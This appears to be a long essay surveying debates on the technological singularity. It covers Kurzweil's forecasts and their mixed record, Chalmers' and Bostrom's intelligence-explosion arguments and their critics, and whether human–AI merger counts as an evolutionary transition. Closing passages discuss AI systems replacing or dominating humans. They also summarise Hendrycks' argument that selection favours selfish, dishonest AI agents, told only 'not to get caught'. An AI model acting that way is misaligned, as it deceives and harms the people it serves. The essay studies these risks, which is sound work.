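Each epoch produces the means of creating the next. DNA produced brains, and people used their brains and hands to build technology. The singularity begins with the fifth epoch, when people merge their thinking with the machines they have made. In the sixth, intelligence spreads outwards from Earth and rearranges matter into forms that can compute.

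He expected the merger to happen inside the brain. *Celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a reissue of older essays, describes robots the size of blood cells that would enter the brain through its smallest blood vessels, without surgery, and exchange signals with nerve cells and one another. The robots would multiply a person's connections between nerve cells, which number about a hundred trillion, by a million. People could think faster, remember more and download a language instead of studying it. They could also enter virtual worlds that replaced every signal from their senses.

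Kurzweil expected the biological part of a person's thinking to stay about the same size while the machine part at least doubled every year. He expected the total power of machine intelligence to overtake that of all human brains around 2030. After that, most of an enhanced person's thinking would eventually happen in the machines.

This is why his singularity looks like human evolution rather than replacement. Good and Vinge imagined a machine that leaves its makers behind, and Moravec called future robots our "evolutionary heirs", which suggests that they would outlive us. In Kurzweil's version, a woman born in 2000 might get her first brain robots at 35 and do nearly all her thinking with machines by 60. She would still remember her school and her parents, and no machine would have taken her place. Kurzweil writes that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", and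 he calls this the next step in evolution.

But on Kurzweil's own timetable, computers reach the human level by 2029, before the technology for joining them to brains is ready. People would then have to catch up with independent machines. Brain implants in 2026 are still mostly experimental aids for patients who have lost speech or movement. If a working merger comes decades after human-level AI, the machines might continue without people.

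"Merger" is also a little generous as a description, given the arithmetic. If machine thinking equals biological thinking in 2030 and doubles every year, the biological share will be about one part in 30,000 by 2045 and one in a million by 2050. The biological part may still matter a great deal, since a small part of a system can set its goals. Kurzweil's argument depends on something like this, but he doesn't show how the biological part would stay in charge.

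Kurzweil is more troubled about personal identity. In one of the reissued essays, he imagines that someone scans him in his sleep and makes a perfect copy. He reasons that the copy isn't him, because he could still be lying there, and that destroying the original would be the end of him. Replacing his brain bit by bit leads to the same final state, with a new Kurzweil and no old one, so he concludes that gradual replacement "also means the end of me". But he leaves the puzzle open, because the body replaces its own atoms all the time and he doesn't think he dies every few weeks.

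One possible reply is that two processes can have the same result but mean different things for the person. A company that replaces its staff over forty years is still the same company, but one that closes and reopens across the road with identical staff may not be. If this reply fails, the merger would slowly replace people while they believed they were growing.

Kurzweil expects superhuman intelligences to seem like devoted servants to people who refuse enhancement, and to use only a trivial portion of their capacity to meet those people's needs. He also expects these intelligences to respect their biological origins. Good was more cautious and made docility a condition of his forecast.

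### Milestones that crowd towards the present

The most striking evidence for the longer history is Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart. It plots how long ago each milestone happened against how long the next one took to arrive. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step is ten times the last. The points run from the origin of life to the personal computer and fall close to a straight line. Cells appeared two billion years after the origin of life, while the World Wide Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer.

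Critics object that the chart counts too many recent events. Suppose important events had happened at a steady rate, but people recalled fewer the further back they looked. They might list one event from 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and one from 10,000. The gaps would be 90, 900 and 9,000 years, and the chart would still show a straight line toward the present.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, made a related objection in 2006. Because the chart measures time back from today, the events seem to converge on whatever year its author lives in. A scholar in 1900 could have drawn much the same line through the printing press, the steam engine, the telegraph and the telephone.

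Some of the crowding also comes from the choice of biological events. The chart has separate points for mammals, primates, apes, the human family, the genus *Homo* and *Homo sapiens*. Each group lies inside the one before, so it has to be younger. A chart that traced the ancestry of beetles in the same way could seem to show evolution speeding up towards beetles.

Kurzweil replies that the line doesn't depend on his own selection. He combined fifteen lists, from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and got the same trend with more scatter. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked convenient events, but it doesn't do much to answer the charge of over-counting, because the people who made the lists were also humans living in the present.

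The acceleration itself is real. Life was single-celled for a very long time, and stone tools changed less in 100,000 years than telephones did in twenty. The chart adds little to these examples, and its straight line can't be used to date a future event.

### Whether a new curve always takes over

The physicist Theodore Modis helped to build this evidence but rejected the conclusion. He had grouped the events from the lists into 28 clusters, which Kurzweil used for another version of the chart. But Modis thought the milestones fitted a logistic curve at least as well as an exponential one, which meant that the rate of change was near its peak and the gaps between milestones would soon lengthen. He argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, and that a logistic curve that seems about to explode typically grows only about another hundredfold.

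Kurzweil agrees that each technology levels off, but argues that growth continues across successive technologies. He also accepts that matter and energy can support only a limited amount of computing, but according to his models, civilisation won't come near that limit this century.

Past data can't settle this argument, because a logistic curve stays within 1 percent of an exponential until it reaches 1 percent of its ceiling. Modis needs an independent reason to think the ceiling is close. A distant physical limit doesn't prove Kurzweil right either, because growth can stop much earlier for lack of money, demand or a good successor technology.

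Air travel shows how that can happen. Jet engines took over from propellers in the 1950s and made passenger flights much faster. Engineers then built supersonic aircraft, the obvious next step, but they were noisy and burned too much fuel. Airliners today cruise at about the speed of the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958. Computing has had a far longer run of successful handovers, so Kurzweil was right to expect more of them, but "law" is too strong a word for that record.

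### Cheaper computing and greater intelligence

Kurzweil draws a conclusion about intelligence from a curve that measures the cost of computing. The two can change at very different rates, as they did in computer chess.

Kurzweil concedes that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", but he argues that the software is within reach because evolution has already produced a working example. With its repetitions removed, the human genome specifies the brain's initial design in about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of a word processor in 2001. In his view, a newborn brain is therefore simple enough to understand, and it gains most of its complexity by learning.

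The neuroscientist David Linden replied that Kurzweil confused collecting biological data with understanding it. Data may grow exponentially while understanding grows linearly. Kurzweil's favourite example, the sequencing of the human genome, supports Linden. Sceptics said in 1990 that it would take a century or more, and scientists finished slightly ahead of their fifteen-year schedule, but reading the sequence didn't tell them what most of it does. The genome's byte count is misleading for a similar reason, because a genome builds a brain only inside a living cell that already contains the machinery to use it.

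Brain science has moved much more slowly than Kurzweil expected. In 2005 he thought people would understand every region of the human brain in detail within two decades. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

AI advanced anyway, when engineers trained large artificial networks on text without first working out how the brain works. Some of the basic methods dated from the 1980s but became powerful only when computing was cheap enough to run them on a vast scale. So Kurzweil was wrong about where the software would come from, but his emphasis on computing power has held up better than many of his critics expected. It is still unclear how much intelligence each further doubling of computing power adds, and his price curve doesn't measure this.

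### Kurzweil's forecasting record

Kurzweil has made enough dated forecasts for people to count how many came true. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains many predictions for 2009. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of them and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as successes and claimed a success rate of 86 percent.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, asked volunteers to judge the same chapter. He divided it into 172 statements and published the results in 2013. The volunteers made 531 judgements:

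| Judgement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Could not decide | 73 | 14% |
| Weakly false | 101 | 19% |
| False | 129 | 24% |

The two scores differ partly because Kurzweil graded his own predictions. He counted forecasts as essentially correct if they came true a little late, and critics complained that he sometimes gave himself credit for predicting that a technology would be common when it merely existed. Armstrong's volunteers had no stake in the result and took the wording more literally. The two scores also rest on different divisions of the text, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

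Kurzweil's forecasts about portable computers were impressive. He expected machines the size of a tablet or smaller with good displays, and people were buying smartphones in large numbers by 2009. His forecasts about how people would use computers were often wrong. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he predicted that by 2009 "computers will disappear" and that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina. Getting about half right is still respectable for ten-year forecasts about a fast-moving field.

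The twenty-year forecasts did worse. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, who rated more than half of them flatly false. The medical forecasts were especially weak. Kurzweil had expected life expectancy to pass 100 by 2019, but in the United States it was about 79. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil told him it would take five to ten. The weight-loss drugs that spread in the 2020s work differently, mainly by reducing appetite.

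This record is a reason to push Kurzweil's later dates back, especially those for brain robots and the merger, which depend on medicine as well as computing. It is a weaker reason to push back his 2029 date for AI, because AI progress since 2020 has surprised many people who once thought him absurdly optimistic.

Kurzweil's 2024 book kept both of his dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. His standard for 2029 is less clear. In 2005 he wrote of passing the Turing test, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". These standards differ, because a machine might pass a conversation test and still be unable to run a laboratory or repair a boiler.

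A public bet should at least settle the narrower version. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with 20,000 dollars at stake. Their rules require three judges to interview each candidate for two hours, a much harder test than the five-minute chats in which judges have already mistaken language models for people.

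## 2010 to 2025: philosophers test the intelligence explosion argument

Kurzweil relied on growth curves, and his critics mostly argued about his data. Philosophers instead went back to Good's argument and asked whether its conclusion follows. David Chalmers, a philosopher known mainly for his work on consciousness, gave the best-known reconstruction in *The Singularity* (2010). He wrote the argument as numbered premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which one was false.

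He uses three labels. AI means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon.
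4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war or a ban. In the argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, so it could still hold if nothing happened until 2200. Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

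Chalmers gives two reasons to accept the first premise. First, the brain seems to be a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers reply that a simulated brain would not really understand anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by judging intelligence only by what a system does, because a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

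The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. People can already reliably produce human-level intelligence by having children, but nobody can extend that method to produce geniuses on demand. Simulating a brain has the same drawback, since a more accurate copy only gets closer to the original. Developers can extend machine learning, however, by improving the learning program or training it for longer. They have since built their strongest systems this way, so the second premise looks better supported now than it did in 2010.

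### The proportionality premise

The third premise describes the explosion. Suppose people create a machine that is 10 percent more intelligent than they are. If it is also 10 percent better at designing intelligent machines, it can create a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and that successor can do the same. This reasoning assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

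The conclusion is very sensitive to this assumption. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, on some scale where that makes sense, and each generation gains 10 percent, the forty-ninth machine gets there. Chalmers also considers gains that halve each time, which level off about 21 percent above the human designers.

Some cases fall in between. If each generation's gain is 10 percent divided by the generation's number (10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent and so on), intelligence grows without limit, but a hundredfold increase takes about 60 billion billion generations. So even if shrinking gains can eventually produce vastly greater intelligence, they may not do so soon.

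Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system, and only over the number of generations that superintelligence requires, which is 49 in the example. His evidence for it is thin, though. He suggests that a 10 percent gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 percent, and he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their design ability was fairly small, but Turing's work led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing important.

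Thorstad (2024) makes two objections to this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the fiftieth improvement would help as much as the first. Second, it equates intelligence with design ability, but some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was, and they didn't design a computer. Both objections seem right, and they leave the most important premise with little support beyond intuition.

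Chalmers had pointed to the thesis as the most promising place to attack. Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, he answered 26 commentaries and said he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might lose interest in building such machines or actively prevent it. An AI+ machine might also decline to build a successor, either because its designers made it that way or because it worked out that a successor would not be in its interests. But an early machine that greatly valued making better machines could restart the series. When Chalmers discussed a possible ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not impose one, because a ban would make a foreign power more likely to build the machine first.

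### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, divided superintelligence into three kinds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of human thinking in about nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking, roughly as humans are better at it than chimpanzees.

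Speed superintelligence adds thinking time and collective superintelligence adds thinkers, so only quality superintelligence differs in kind rather than amount. Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that who would notice an explosion in speed, if anyone, depends on what has sped up. If a simulated person and her whole simulated world ran a thousand times faster, she would have breakfast and go to work as usual, and only people outside would see anything strange.

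The distinction matters for Vinge's claim that the future will become incomprehensible, because that claim depends on a better kind of mind. It matters less for the practical effects. Chalmers points out that even if gains in intelligence tail off, a modest gain combined with a large increase in speed would produce some of the effects of an explosion. Bostrom also thought that any of the three kinds of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others. Faster or more numerous minds could then lead to a better kind of mind, but only if ordinary minds can design one when given enough time and enough others to work with.

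To estimate how fast this would go, Bostrom proposed a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is resistance to improvement, or how much effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. In his best-known example, a system doubles in ability every 18 months while humans do all the work at a constant rate. Then it starts to contribute to its own design. Let I be its ability, with I = 1 at the moment when it contributes as much as the humans do, and let t be the time in months after that. His figures follow from this equation:

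dI/dt = k × (1 + I) × I, where k = (ln 2)/18, or about 0.039

In the brackets, 1 is the human effort and I is the system's own. The last I reflects Bostrom's assumption that resistance to improvement halves when the system's ability doubles. In this model, ability doubles after seven and a half months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

Changing only the assumption about resistance gives very different results:

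| As ability rises, resistance | Ability after 18 months | Ability after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion | infinite | no finite value |
| stays constant | 3 | 2,047 |
| rises in proportion | 2.1 | 9.6 |

Bostrom based the top row on Moore's law. He argued that if capacity doubled every 18 months under constant effort, resistance must have been falling. Thorstad replies that the effort grew greatly, with each doubling of chip capacity taking about eighteen times as much research by 2014 as in 1971. He also doubts that intelligence kept pace with hardware. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

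Bostrom had other reasons to expect low resistance. A machine might learn a great deal quickly by reading a whole library, or a single clever idea about software might be all that was missing. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the library and has made only limited progress with it, and that Bostrom offers no evidence that such an idea exists. The chip record removes the main historical support for the top row, though it doesn't settle how hard AI software is to improve.

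### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad is willing to assume that machines will reach roughly human intelligence. He disputes the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers this so unlikely to begin with that only very strong evidence could make it credible.

His main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later one takes longer. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He argues that artificial researchers would face the same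 problem, because the easy ideas would be gone for them too.

This shows that each step gets harder, but the steps get slower only if difficulty grows faster than research capacity. Solomonoff's sum, for example, still reaches infinity if each doubling takes somewhat more work than the last. The number of human researchers can't grow in step with their discoveries, but the number of AI researchers might, if each software improvement let the same chips run more of them.

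Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks, which he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues, is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the remaining tenth doesn't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. The need for large training runs or new factories might limit AI research in this way. A fixed bottleneck rules out an infinite speedup, but a tenfold one would still mean a decade of progress every year, a lot more than most people are prepared for.

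Some of the physical limits are laws of nature. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and at that size quantum effects start to interfere. Other limits are practical, such as the heat a chip can stand and the billions of dollars a new chip factory costs. Chalmers conceded that physics sets a ceiling, but replied that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to it. That is a good reason to think machines could go well beyond us, but we can't infer from it how fast they would do so. The practical limits do affect the pace, but mainly for hardware, so they would do less to slow an explosion that came from better software on existing chips.

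Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, replied to this and other recent criticism by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is easier to support, much less vulnerable to the usual objections, and nearly as worrying for AI safety. This is a sensible answer to Thorstad, because a burst of progress that ended after two years could still leave people with machines they didn't know how to control. They are also defending a weaker claim than Good did, since he thought the explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

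They also defend the strong version, using a mathematical model and evidence on how quickly research improves software. The key measure is the return to research, the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In a simple model where better software means proportionally more AI researchers, progress speeds up if the return is above 1 and slows down if it is below. After they shared a draft online, a reader noticed a misprint in one of their 90 percent ranges, and Kirk-Giannini agreed that the lower end should be 0.82, not 0.082. The corrected range, 0.82 to 2.42, is mostly above 1 but includes some values below it.

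The model also assumes that doubling effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. The same reader objected that each human researcher brings different ideas and training, while copies of one AI are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied with the case of Ava, a talented engineer whom a company could duplicate. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring ordinary engineers has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader accepted this for a couple of Avas but expected diminishing returns after that. The reader argued that a company staffed entirely by Avas would produce groupthink, because they would share her blind spots and science advances through disagreement between different people. Neither had data on how large teams of copies perform.

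### Chollet: intelligence needs a world and a culture

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a different argument against the idea in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). Crivello quotes his main points in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet holds that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and that there is no general intelligence apart from such a system. He doubted that a human brain in the body of an octopus would survive more than a few days.

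He also argued that the environment, rather than the brain, now limits human intelligence. Many people with exceptional test scores lead ordinary lives, because talent needs the right problem at the right time. Most of what makes people capable is stored outside their heads, in language, books and tools. No single human could design an AI alone, so Chollet saw no reason to think a single AI could design a better one. Civilisation already improves its own tools, at what he thought was a roughly steady pace. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expected intelligence to keep growing linearly.

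Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had mocked the belief that intelligence gives its owner almost supernatural power over the world. Yudkowsky replied that, from a chimpanzee's perspective, humans do have such power, and that the civilisation of 2017 could seem magical to someone from 1517.

The chimpanzee is the better example, because chimpanzees that grow up in human homes don't learn physics, so access to a culture is not enough without the right kind of brain. The comparison with 1517 helps Chollet instead, since people's brains have hardly changed in five hundred years and nearly all the difference lies in what they have inherited from their culture. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) calls this wider ability "techne", the power to solve problems with technological artifacts and other aids,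 and distinguishes it from an individual's intelligence.

Yudkowsky also mentioned the board game Go. In October 2017, the company DeepMind had announced a program that started from random moves and within days played far better than any human, without studying human games. The environment was no bottleneck because a computer can play millions of Go games against itself, though it can't run millions of clinical trials that way. AI research probably falls between Go and clinical trials, since a program can test some ideas in minutes while others need months on thousands of chips.

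Chollet's argument from the "no free lunch" theorem fails. The theorem shows that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that this is a trivial result about random problems. Real problems have patterns, and a mind that is better at finding them has an advantage.

Chollet's argument is strongest against the older scenario of a single isolated program that rewrites itself until it is superintelligent. It is much weaker against a laboratory that runs a million AI researchers, because language models have already absorbed a large part of written culture, and a million of them with tools and chips would be the sort of larger system that Chollet thinks produces inventions. They would still have to wait for experiments, so his remaining objection is mostly a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes.

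### Walsh: one word for many abilities

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh accepts that machines may become more intelligent than people but doubts that runaway growth would follow. He objects that the argument treats intelligence as one quantity. A machine could get much better at a task without getting much better at improving its own ability. Results also depend on the choice of scale, as they do with chess ratings. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises his point that growth may look exponential on one measure and linear on another.

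Chalmers had anticipated the first complaint. His argument works without general intelligence as long as some ability helps its owner create systems with more of that ability. Programming is a plausible candidate. If good programmers can write programs that program better than they do, and those programs can do the same, programming ability can explode by itself. Other abilities would rise with it to the extent that they are linked to it.

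This rescues the argument but weakens its conclusion. Chalmers admits that programming ability might correlate more closely with scientific ability than with wisdom or happiness. He adds that a superb programmer might be able to build other systems with the missing abilities. That seems likely for any ability a program can score, but less likely for settling a border dispute, where nobody can specify a good answer in advance.

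Walsh has two further objections. The first, much like Vinge's, is that a dog would never beat a decent chess player, however fast it thought. This counts against an explosion driven only by faster thinking, but not against one in which each machine is better designed than the last. The second is that people flatter themselves when they treat the human level as a special threshold. But people do all or most AI research until machines can replace them, so machines that matched human researchers at it would change how the work proceeds. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) goes through six of Walsh's arguments and shows that he himself had made similar ones a year earlier, but he still leans towards expecting a singularity.

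### Possible, but how likely and how fast?

The philosophers' argument shows that an intelligence explosion is possible, in the sense that no known law of nature rules it out and no critic has found a contradiction in it. It doesn't show that an explosion is likely or how fast it would be. The likelihood depends on the proportionality thesis, for which Chalmers had one example. The claim that it would happen "soon" was stipulated, based mainly on the expectation that later machines would run on faster hardware.

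Critics can also claim too much. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion despite sixty years of effort. But Good's argument is about what happens once a machine is better than people at designing AI, and no such machine existed during those sixty years. The lack of an explosion in that time is therefore poor evidence about the mechanism, though it is a good reason to distrust people who predict when one will happen.

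Proportionality is the one premise that only measurement can settle. Applied to AI research, it is the claim that a gain in an AI system's ability to do the research leads to at least as large a gain in its successor, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find and experiments being slow. Economists have expressed versions of this claim in numbers. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assigns separate returns to making AI more efficient and making it more capable. In its model, with other inputs fixed, an explosion happens only if both returns are greater than 1.

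## 2016 to 2026: would it be a step in evolution?

Even if both of those returns turn out to be well above 1, it would not follow that the resulting explosion was a step in evolution. Biologists have their own standard for the big steps, and it has little to do with speed or intelligence. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry picked out eight changes that made life more complex:

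| Transition | What changed |
|---|---|
| Copying molecules gathered inside compartments | Larger reproducing unit |
| Separate genes joined into chromosomes | Larger reproducing unit |
| DNA took over from RNA as the store of genes, and proteins took over most of the cell's work | New way to pass on information |
| Simple cells combined into complex cells | Larger reproducing unit |
| Organisms began to reproduce sexually | New way to pass on information |
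| Single cells formed animals, plants and fungi | Larger reproducing unit |
| Solitary animals formed colonies with sterile workers | Larger reproducing unit |
| Primate groups became human societies with language | New way to pass on information |

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry (1999), in *The origins of life*, describe the transitions as fundamental changes in how life stores information and passes it between generations. They also noticed that in many transitions, units that once reproduced on their own could afterwards reproduce only as part of something larger, though they never claimed that every transition does both. Greater intelligence is not a criterion, and the large human brain is not listed as a separate transition. Language is listed because it gave people a new way to pass on what they know.

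Some biologists prefer a narrower list. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) leave out the genetic code, sex and language, and keep only the cases that produced a new kind of individual. To qualify, the parts must depend on each other so completely that none can reproduce alone any more, and have so little conflict among them that the whole behaves like a single organism. Honeybee colonies meet both conditions, but human societies meet neither, because people can have children without belonging to any particular society and often compete with their neighbours.

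### How two cells became one

The cells of animals, plants and fungi descend from a partnership that began roughly two billion years ago between a bacterium and an archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks much like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. At first, each partner could live and divide without the other.

At some point the bacterium came to live inside the archaeon, and the host's daughter cells inherited it. A bacterium that harmed its host now also harmed the home of its own descendants, so selection favoured bacteria that helped their hosts. The bacterium's descendants lost most of their genes or passed them to the host, and became the mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy. Human mitochondria can't survive on their own and have 37 genes left, compared with about 20,000 protein-coding genes in the cell's nucleus.

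Some conflict is still possible, because a mitochondrion that copied itself faster could spread even if this harmed the cell. In most animals, offspring get their mitochondria only from the mother, so competing lines from two parents rarely end up in the same cell. The complex cell therefore meets both of West's conditions. The partners first became useful to each other, then became one individual because they also began to reproduce together.

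### Digital information as a new kind of inheritance

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016) argue in *Information in the Biosphere* that a transition of similar importance is already under way. They base their case on how information is passed on. Computers store information and copy it with very few errors, much as cells do with DNA, and programs act on it. Some files spread while others remain single copies, which the researchers treat as a form of selection. New variants appear when people or programs edit and combine old ones.

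Gillings and colleagues estimate that the world stored about 5 × 10²¹ bytes of digital information in 2014, some 500 times as much as it would take to record the genome of every living person. The total had doubled about every two and a half years for three decades. All the DNA in the cells on Earth holds about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes. They calculate that digital storage would match this in about 110 years if it kept growing by 30 to 38 percent a year, but 110 years is right only for 38 percent growth. At 30 percent, it would take about 135 years.

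But the amount of information isn't one of the criteria. A billion more copies of a video would bring the date closer without changing how inheritance works. And most of what computers store is human culture, which people could already pass on by speaking, writing and printing. *Information in the Biosphere* also acknowledges that digital selection works differently from biological selection, because people mostly change files on purpose before passing them on.

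Digital copying may still count as a major transition in human culture. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) lists seven transitions in culture and seven in biology, with language as the bridge between them. The move to digital storage fits well among the cultural ones, but it has not changed biological inheritance, since babies born in 2026 still get all their genes from their parents.

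### Could humans and AI become one unit?

Paul Rainey, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, asks instead whether people and AI could become a larger reproducing unit. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that a simple rule could start the process. Suppose a law required everyone to have an AI device, and required parents to copy what was on theirs to their child's. The AI would not have to be inside the body or the genes. Selection could act on each pair of person and device if three things were true:

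- The pairs differ, because each AI has learned from a different person.
- A child's pair resembles the parents' pair, because the child inherits both genes and software.
- Some pairs leave more children than others, perhaps because one AI gives better advice about health or finding a partner.

Rainey's evidence that an outside rule can do this comes from an experiment with bacteria. His colleagues filled 60 small wells with a mixture of red and green bacteria of the same strain. The green ones grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours, the researchers kept the 30 wells closest to an even mixture and used two samples from each to start 60 new ones. In a comparison group, they chose the 30 wells at random. After 35 rounds, green had taken over every well in the random group, but the selected group still had both colours because choosing whole communities had overcome the green bacteria's advantage.

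This is good evidence that selection can maintain a partnership that would otherwise break down, but weaker evidence about how soon people could form one. Those 35 rounds took 70 days, while 35 human generations take about 875 years. A parliament could pass Rainey's law in a week, and people could come to depend on their devices through habit within a few years, but natural selection would take centuries to make that dependence part of their biology.

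Rainey points out that parents already hand down phones with their apps and data. But most children use the same few AI models as everyone else, so the models add little to the inherited differences between families that selection could act on.

A later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026), considers AI systems that reproduce by themselves and AI systems that businesses pass on. For example, a company could store its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI, then copy the AI to a new city and recruit people there. The new branch would resemble the old one. If such branches competed and founded further branches, selection could act on whole companies. But the employees would still have children in their private lives, not as part of the company's reproduction.

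### Three possible outcomes

The two criteria give different verdicts on the futures that people call the next step in evolution.

| Outcome | Larger reproducing unit? | New way to pass on information? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace humans | No | Yes, if the machines build varied successors that inherit from them | Human extinction plus a new lineage |
| Humans merge with machines, but each child starts without them | No | Only through culture | Cultural change |
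| Neither humans nor machines can reproduce without the other | Yes, if the combined units have offspring like themselves and little internal conflict | Yes | A major transition |

Szathmáry has warned of a new major transition in which AI "will replace or at least dominate humans", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute. The term fits because the broad definition covers any new system of inheritance, but a transition in the history of life need not be a step in human evolution.

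The closest natural comparison to machines outliving humanity is probably contagious cancer. Thousands of years ago, cells from one dog's tumour began to spread to other dogs, and their descendants still live as a separate lineage. These cells have dog DNA, but nobody calls them the next stage of dog evolution. The machines would likewise have begun as part of human life and then continued separately. If they wore out because nobody was left to run the chip factories, the only lasting result would be human extinction.

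A merger of the kind Kurzweil describes could change people's lives more than anything since farming without changing what their children inherit biologically. A brain implant, like a cochlear implant, isn't passed on to a baby. Merging two minds also differs from merging two lines of inheritance. A person might think as one with a machine that her children never inherit, and a family might hand down an AI for generations without merging their minds with it. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what else a human–AI pair with some properties of an evolutionary individual would need to count as a single mind.

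The remaining outcome is the only one that would be a major transition that included humans. It would require people and AI to depend on each other, and it would also require many human-AI units, such as thousands of families or communities with their own AI lineages. Natural selection needs a population of units that differ and have offspring. If one worldwide AI system supplied all fertility treatment and people kept its power stations running, neither side could do without the other, but there would be only one unit and so no population for selection to act on.

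People would not necessarily be in charge of such a unit. The archaeon and the bacterium both survive in the complex cell, but the archaeon's line shaped the nucleus, while the bacterium's became the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* warns that humans could end up in the mitochondria's position, essential but subordinate, even though they made the AI. Rainey doesn't claim that this will happen, only that selection on the combined unit would not depend on who started it.

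### Hendrycks: natural selection favours selfish AI

AI systems might evolve without any merger. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and unequal success). He argues that AI systems will meet all three, and that because natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

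Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an AI spread at the expense of humans, whether or not it is intended. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options and will sometimes make more money. Other companies copy the rival or go out of business, so dishonest agents can become common even if nobody wants them. Natural selection sometimes produces altruism, mainly among relatives and among animals that can repay favours, but Hendrycks argues that these mechanisms may not make machines altruistic towards people they no longer need.

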